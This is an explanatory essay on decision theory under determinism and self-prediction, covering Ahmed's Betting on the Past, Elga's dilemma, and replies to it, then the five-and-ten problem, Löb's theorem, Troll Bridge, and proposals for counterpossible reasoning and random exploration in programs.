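Either prophecy comes true if she has the toy, but both are false if her sister has it, so an oracle that never errs must then stay silent. Once she hears either prophecy, she can therefore infer, before picking up the sticker, that she has the toy. The oracle can always give a true prophecy to a woman who marks her own gift whatever she hears, and if Santa chooses by tossing a fair coin, that woman gets the toy just as often.

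## Bets against the laws of nature and programs that predict themselves

Someone who hears a prophecy about her own act can suppose that the oracle made a mistake. It is harder for a believer in determinism to suppose that she acts otherwise, because she thinks the complete state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, settles what happens at every other time. Every act but one is then incompatible with the past and the laws, although she doesn't know which acts those are. The difficulty is greater still for a computer program, since its output follows from its code and its input by logic alone. In both cases, choosing still requires making sense of "if I did otherwise".

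### Betting on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed used determinism to raise a problem for CDT in a case known as Betting on the Past. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes in determinism but also thinks that she can choose freely. She must take one of two bets on a proposition P, raising her hand for Bet 1 or lowering it for Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

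| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (she raises her hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (she lowers her hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Nothing Suzie does can affect the world of 10 million BC, so under CDT she uses the same probability p that P is true for both bets:

U(Bet 1) = 10 × p − (1 − p) = 11 × p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10 × (1 − p) = 11 × p − 10.

Bet 1 scores $9 more than Bet 2 whatever p is. But if she takes Bet 1, the past can't have determined that she would lower her hand, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Under EDT the bets score −1 and 1, so she takes Bet 2. Ahmed points out that a bookmaker could take a dollar from a follower of CDT every time the follower agreed to bet.

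The trouble comes from the possible worlds that CDT uses to evaluate acts. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the closest world in which someone acts differently has the same past as ours until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" breaks one of our laws. For example, a neuron fires that didn't actually fire. If Suzie in fact takes Bet 2, then in the closest world where she takes Bet 1, the distant past is the same, so P is still true and she wins $10. But she can win only in a world where our laws have been broken. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting $1 at ten to one that the laws will be broken in the next few minutes, when she is certain that they won't be.

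A causalist might want to cross out the two impossible outcomes, which would leave a choice between a sure loss of $1 and a sure gain of $1. Ordinary CDT doesn't allow this, because it gives weight to outcomes that the chooser knows are not actual, as it did to the two middle rows in No Difference.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has the same structure, and many causalists are content to take both boxes there. Ahmed answers that everyone he has tried his case on, in seminars and pubs, prefers Bet 2, and that the causalists among them denied that their theory recommended Bet 1. His case also requires only a belief in determinism, which many sensible people hold, rather than a supernatural predictor.

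Another reply is that Suzie's act does influence the past. On a view like Price's, causation is whatever a free agent could exploit, so P depends causally on what she does and CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed objects that, if determinism is true, this would make every human act a cause of all its own causes, which he thinks has little to do with what anyone means by "cause".

Another possible objection is that Suzie may not be free, in which case decision theory has no advice for her. Ahmed replies that decision theory is meant to apply to the choices people actually face, free or not, and that laws of chance raise the same problem. Suppose the bets are on another proposition about the past, Q, which is 20% probable if she takes Bet 1 and 80% probable if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. On average,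 Bet 1 is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.20 and Bet 2 is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = $0.20, but CDT recommends Bet 1 because it pays $2 more than Bet 2 whether or not Q is true. This version is less persuasive because it is an ordinary Newcomb's problem with an 80% accurate predictor, and causalists have already accepted poor average winnings in those.

### Elga's dilemma

An obvious repair is to hold the laws fixed instead of the past. Cian Dorr argues that if determinism is true and someone had acted differently, the laws would still have held, but the past would have been slightly different all the way back. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes that on this view CDT gives the recommendations Ahmed wants.

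But this only moves the problem. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, adapts two of Ahmed's cases to show the symmetry. In one, the bets are on the proposition that no miracle ever occurs. In the other, they are on the proposition that the universe started in a particular state, c. The chooser is certain of both propositions.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
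|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take Bet A and collect $10. But on Lewis's account, any act she doesn't perform would have needed a miracle. If she takes Bet A in the case about miracles, she must think that Bet B would have paid $11. If she takes Bet B, she must think that Bet A would have paid nothing. Bet B scores $1 higher either way, so on this account she should bet on a miracle that she is certain won't happen. Dorr's account gives the right answer for the bet about miracles but fails in the same way for the bet about the initial state.

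Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no better account of supposition avoids this difficulty. His proof covers every theory, including EDT and most forms of CDT, that scores an act by supposing that the agent performs it and averaging over the resulting probabilities. He asks what such a theory recommends in two problems.

In the first, someone is confident that a deterministic theory, D, is true. She can endorse D by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. She cares only about speaking the truth, so surely she should endorse D.

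In the second case, she has the same probabilities but different desires. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She very much wants H to be true, but she slightly prefers to keep her hand down. H is about the past, so this is a Newcomb problem with H in place of the million. A causalist should keep her hand down, however much she cares about H.

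To get that advice, she must not treat raising her hand as making H any more probable. Suppose, then, that H keeps its probability, h, whichever act she supposes. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true as well, so on that supposition D has a probability of at most h. If she keeps her hand down and D is true, H must be false, so D has a probability of at most 1 − h. Therefore, in the first problem,

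score of endorsing D ≤ h

score of denying D ≥ 1 − (1 − h) = h.

If h is 0.6, someone who is 99% sure that theory D is true gives endorsing D a score of at most 0.6 and denying it a score of at least 0.6, so she has no reason to endorse it.

She also can't insist on holding both H and D fixed, because D's probability would then have to be at most h and also at most 1 − h, so it couldn't be above one half. *Decision-making under determinism* attributes the difficulty to the fact that the distant past and the laws are both outside her control, but together they entail what she does, which is supposed to be within her control.

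Elga considers the ways to reject each assumption, finds a drawback to every one, and admits that he wishes he didn't have to choose.

### Leaving out what would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, defend giving law-breaking outcomes no weight, which ordinary CDT doesn't allow. For each act, the chooser drops the states of the world in which she knows the act would break a law. She then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to add up to one and applies CDT's formula. For Suzie's Bet 1, this leaves only the state in which P is false, and for Bet 2, only the state in which P is true. The bets score −1 and 1 respectively, so she takes Bet 2.

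In their own example, Simone is 99% confident of a proposition about the past. If it is true, accepting a bet on it wins her a car worth $10,000, and otherwise accepting costs her $10. But she knows that if the proposition is true, the laws determine that she won't accept. With that confidence, CDT scores accepting at

0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.90 dollars,

though the only thing that can happen to her if she accepts is that she loses $10. Sandgren and Williamson's theory scores it at −10.

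That looks a lot like conditioning on the act. They answer that Simone ignores the car because winning it would break a law, which is a fact about the world, not about what her act is evidence for. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, a mistaken prediction breaks no law, so she ignores no possible outcome and takes both boxes. If the predictor worked from the laws and could be wrong only if a law were broken, the same rule would seem to recommend taking one box.

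The philosopher James Joyce holds that a case like Suzie's isn't a genuine decision, because each possible past leaves her only one act. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a choice among three acts, where each possible past rules out only one. The first act pays $100 in the one possible past that rules it out and nothing in the others. Each of the other two acts pays $10 in every possible past that allows it. The chooser always has two acts available, so she has a decision to make even by Joyce's standard. It would be absurd to choose the first act in the hope of $100, and leaving out the impossible outcomes gives the three acts scores of 0, 10 and 10 respectively.

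Small doubts are more awkward. Suppose Suzie is only 99% sure that the past and the laws settle her choice in the way P requires. If she may drop an outcome only when she is certain that it breaks a law, all four outcomes come back and she should take Bet 1, which she can expect to lose her money:

0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.89 dollars.

If high confidence is enough, at some point a tiny change in confidence reverses the advice. Sandgren and Williamson leave the question open and say they have no firm intuition about the case.

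In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that a chooser should ask how likely a good outcome is in worlds where she performs the act and everything her decision doesn't affect is as it actually is. She should also assume that there are such worlds. He thinks CDT is wrong to ask instead what the act would cause. It follows from his view that she should use EDT on the supposition that unaffected facts determine her act and CDT on the supposition that they don't, and then average the results, weighted by her confidence in each supposition.

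Suppose Suzie gives determination the same weight, w, for both bets, and that P is false if nothing determines her act. Bet 1 loses $1 either way. Bet 2 scores w − 10 × (1 − w), which is better than −1 if w is above 9/11, or about 82%. A small change in her confidence can still change which bet scores higher, but only when the two scores are already close.

Kment's rule has a drawback in Newcomb's problem. A convinced determinist thinks that the distant past and the laws determine her act, and her decision affects neither of them. So by the rule she should follow EDT there too and take one box. With the usual prizes and a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favours one box by $979,000 and CDT favours two by $1,000, so a weight of about 0.1% on determination would seem to be enough to favour one-boxing. Kment accepts that his view disagrees with CDT in some versions of the problem, and he rejects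 the current form of the dominance principle behind two-boxing. Many causalists would regard that as giving up the case that persuaded them of CDT.

### When the chooser's confidence moves

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco questions Elga's assumption that the chooser has the same probabilities in both problems. In Death in Damascus, a traveller's confidence about where he would go changed the scores of the two cities, and so changed which way he leaned. Fusco argues that the prizes on offer can push a chooser's confidence about her own act in different directions.

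Her example is a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. She is 75% confident that she will stay, and just as confident that an excellent predictor has predicted this. Suppose the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. Under CDT, staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has one of $3.75, so she becomes surer that she will stay. Suppose instead that the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and that another $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever it predicted. Going is then worth $5 more than staying, so she becomes surer that she will go, even though she started with the same probabilities as in the first case.

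Similarly, in Elga's problems she could become confident that she will raise her hand in the bet on D and that she won't in the Newcomb problem. The proof shows only that no single set of probabilities can justify both acts, and by the time she acts, her probabilities would differ between the two problems.

This answers the proof as Elga states it, but it seems to help less with the bet on D alone. If she holds the past fixed in that bet, denying D scores at least as well as endorsing it for every value of h, so it doesn't help that h changes. To get the right answer, she has to hold the laws fixed in the bet on the laws and the past fixed in the bet on the past. Elga considers letting the supposition vary with the problem in this way, but finds it hard to say how it should work in a choice that combines the two bets. Fusco observes that the prizes add up in such a choice. Keeping her hand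 down then no longer dominates, unless the small reward for it exceeds the reward for speaking the truth, so a causalist could accept either act.

### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow wants to say, as most people would before meeting these puzzles, that if Suzie had chosen differently, no law would have failed and the early universe would have been no different. If determinism is true, these two claims together seem to imply that everything would have been the same, including her choice. Gallow blocks this inference by rejecting the principle it relies on, which standard theories of counterfactuals accept: if two things would have been true, and together they entail a third, then the third would have been true as well.

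His reason is the rule he drew from Morgenbesser's coin, that we should hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence. Suzie's choice influences neither the laws nor the initial state. With both held fixed, Bet A pays $10 and Bet B pays $1 in each of Gallow's cases, so CDT recommends Bet A both times. Elga's proof doesn't apply, because no single set of probabilities over possible worlds can represent a supposition of this kind.

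Schwarz explains the theory on his blog and says that he isn't convinced. One of his earlier puzzles shows a difficulty for a theory like this. In it, someone has strong evidence about the laws and the exact initial state of the universe. She must affirm or deny that she is right about both, and she wants to speak truly. Clearly she should affirm it. But the claim describes a deterministic world, so it entails either that she affirms it or that she denies it.

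If the combined claim about the laws and the initial state entails that she affirms it, then it would be false if she denied it, and her denial would be true. If it entails that she denies it, then it would be false if she affirmed it, and her affirmation would be false. Denying it is at least as good in both cases. The combined claim fails whether the laws or the initial state would be different. Gallow's theory keeps the claim about the laws and the claim about the initial state true separately, but he has given up the principle that would let him combine them, so he needs another argument to show that the combined claim stays true.

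In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren suggest a bolder way of keeping both, by adding impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals. In such a world, the past and the laws could both be as they are while Suzie does something else. Alternatively, they suggest redescribing the bets with names that pick out the same thing in every possible world. Elga objects that both methods give up fairly basic parts of the usual framework, so their appeal depends on what replaces those parts.

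FDT arguably belongs with the impossible-worlds approach. Working out whether an ancient state of the world determines that Suzie lowers her hand would require working out, among many other things, what her decision procedure outputs. On that reading, P depends on the output just as a second calculator's display depends on the sum. If she supposes that her procedure outputs Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she supposes that it outputs Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She can also endorse laws she believes in, because she need not suppose that they fail. But she does have to suppose that the same past and the same laws entail something other than what they actually entail, which is a counterpossible.

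### The five-and-ten problem

On the usual theory, every counterpossible is true because there is no possible world in which its "if" clause holds and the rest fails. So "If 6288 and 1048 added up to 7337, this calculator would show 7337" is true, and so is "If 6288 and 1048 added up to 7337, this calculator would catch fire". Under a related rule in logic, the principle of explosion, anything follows from a contradiction. This can make a program lose money if it chooses by proving things about itself.

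*Embedded Agency* describes the standard example, the five-and-ten problem. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and has access to its own code and the rules of the game. It reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if the program takes the five it gets x dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets y dollars". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten.

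That may be less safe than it sounds because of the statement S: "if the program takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that S has a proof that the program's search would reach.
2. The program then takes the five and gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The program doesn't take the ten. In arithmetic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the second half of S is true too.
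4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof, in arithmetic, that if S has a proof then S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof.
6. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the five.

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. It states that if arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", then arithmetic proves S. Arithmetic can therefore prove that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because one might expect a sensible system to prove it for every statement.

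The argument for the theorem uses a statement that refers to itself. Let C be the statement "if C has a proof, then S is true". Suppose C has a proof. Then arithmetic proves C, and it also proves that C has a proof, so it proves S. By assumption, if S has a proof then S is true. So if C has a proof, S is true. But that is what C states, and we have just proved it. C therefore has a proof, and S follows. (A program that gives up after a fixed time needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which also holds if the limit is generous enough.)

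Nothing in the program's reasoning is false. In the logician's sense of "if", a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so "if the program takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true because the program never takes the ten. But the program used this statement as the reason for its choice, when the statement is true only because of that choice. In the first section, a chooser who was certain of taking the $1 had no score for the $100 and so took the $1. The program goes further, because it starts with no assumption about what it will do and then proves what it will do.

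Löb's theorem can also help a program. Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so both cooperate.

### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) gives a case that is harder to blame on a badly designed search than the five-and-ten problem, because the bad conclusion comes from something closer to sensible reasoning. A program can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge holds. If the program crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. Nobody seriously expects arithmetic to be inconsistent, so crossing should be safe. The program crosses only if it can prove that crossing is worth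 10.

Let T be the statement "if the program crosses, it gets −10". Suppose that T has a proof and the program crosses anyway. The program must then have found a proof that it gets 10 if it crosses. Arithmetic also proves that the program crossed, because its run can be checked. Arithmetic therefore proves that the program gets both 10 and −10, so arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the program gets −10. So if T has a proof, T is true. By Löb's theorem, T has a proof, so a program that reasons consistently does not cross.

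In the five-and-ten problem, taking the ten "pays nothing" merely because it doesn't happen. The troll's bridge adds a reason why crossing would go badly. If the program crossed despite a proof that crossing was bad, its reasoning would be broken, and the troll punishes broken reasoning. People reason about themselves in the same way when they say "if I ever did that, I'd have to be out of my mind". Crossing may be good evidence of broken reasoning, but that is a poor reason not to cross, because the troll wouldn't punish a program that crossed on good grounds. EDT and CDT's disagreement over whether to judge an act by what it indicates or by what it causes thus recurs in a purely logical setting.

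### Two attempts at counterpossibles

The program needs a way to suppose that it takes the ten without being able to conclude anything at all from that supposition. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, observe that some counterpossibles seem better than others. For example, if every puzzle whose answers are easy to check were also easy to solve, the codes that protect the internet would fail. That seems correct now, and it would still seem correct if mathematicians proved that the "if" clause was impossible.

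Their first attempt intervenes, as FDT does, on a graph node that represents the agent's algorithm. The agent then cooperates with its exact copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0, because it compares only the two mutual outcomes, 2 and 1.

The answer depends entirely on the graph, however, and nobody knows how to draw it. As with MacAskill's calculators, it may be unclear whether two programs run the same algorithm, especially if the code of one has been deliberately scrambled. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph needs two arrows into the opponent's act, one from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. The graph was meant to settle how far a change to the agent's node should spread, but it doesn't settle this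 for programs that merely resemble the agent's.

The second attempt uses no graph. The environment is a program that contains the agent, so a proof about the environment covers the agent's copies even if no one has identified them. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the acts, looking for a proof that "if the agent does this, that outcome results", and returns the first act for which it finds one.

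This order of search solves the five-and-ten problem. The procedure begins with the best outcome, $10, and "if the program takes the ten, it gets $10" follows directly from the rules of the game. If it checked the five first and found a proof that taking the five yields $10, it would take the five and get $5, so arithmetic would be inconsistent. More generally, a misleading proof that an act leads to the best outcome would make the program perform that act and so refute the proof, which means no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent.

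That protection works only when the procedure is choosing for itself. Soares and Fallenstein ask it to find the best act for a different program. The possible outputs are High, Medium and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but the program always outputs Low. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output Medium, and so, by the principle of explosion, that if it outputs Medium, its payoff is 3. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it names Medium as the best act. Nothing refutes the proof, because the other program still outputs Low.

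Another limit is that no computer can always tell whether a proof exists, but Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best act, not a practical program. The procedure also finds no proof to act on when outcomes depend on chance, or when other agents are searching for proofs about it and arithmetic is too weak to settle what they will do. To handle chance, it would have to calculate expected values by supposing that it takes an act it may never take, which was the original problem. Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't clear that a satisfactory general method exists.

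They hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help, meaning a theory of how confident to be in mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues provided one in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to such statements and improves them over time, so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it at limited risk. A program can use it to assign a probability of 0.3 to taking the ten, and then condition on taking it. But as the program gets better at predicting its own acts, the probability of an act that it rejects falls towards zero, and very little then keeps its estimate of that act's payoff accurate. *Embedded Agency* still treated counterpossibles as an open problem in 2019.

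### Acting at random now and then

A simpler remedy is to make sure that every act is possible. The program draws a random number from 1 to 1,000 before it starts its search. If it draws 1, it takes the five. If it draws 2, it takes the ten. Otherwise it reasons as before.

This removes the self-fulfilling proof. Even if S had a proof, the program would still take the ten after drawing a 2, and it would get $10. Step 3 of the argument therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can't be applied. The cost is one unwanted $5 bill in every 1,000 games, or half a cent a game. The draw has to come from outside the program, because computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed rule, and a long enough proof could predict them.

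Soares and Fallenstein nevertheless find this sort of remedy unsatisfactory, because the program then learns what happens when it acts at random, which may not be what would happen if it acted for a reason. A cosmic ray that caused a rare act, and a hospital bill with it, made the same trouble for EDT. A slightly different troll makes it worse. Suppose this one blows up the bridge exactly when the program crosses because of a random draw, and that the program acts at random 1% of the time, crossing on half of those occasions. If it otherwise stays put, every crossing it ever makes ends in an explosion, so it estimates the value of crossing at −10 and goes on staying put. If it otherwise crosses, its estimate is

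(0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 10) / 0.995 = 9.9,

and it goes on crossing. Both habits confirm themselves, and more data won't move the program from the bad one to the good one. A program that has to try everything will also, sooner or later, try something fatal.

Random action can also spoil cooperation between copies. Suppose two copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Both plan to cooperate, but each independently acts at random 1% of the time and defects on half of those occasions. A copy that defects nearly always meets a cooperator, so it gets an average of 0.995 × 3 + 0.005 × 1 = 2.99, while a copy that cooperates averages 1.99. If the copies learn from these averages, both switch to defecting, and each ends up with about 1 instead of about 2. If they used the same random draws,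 their acts would always match, so cooperating would earn 2 and defecting 1, and they would keep cooperating.
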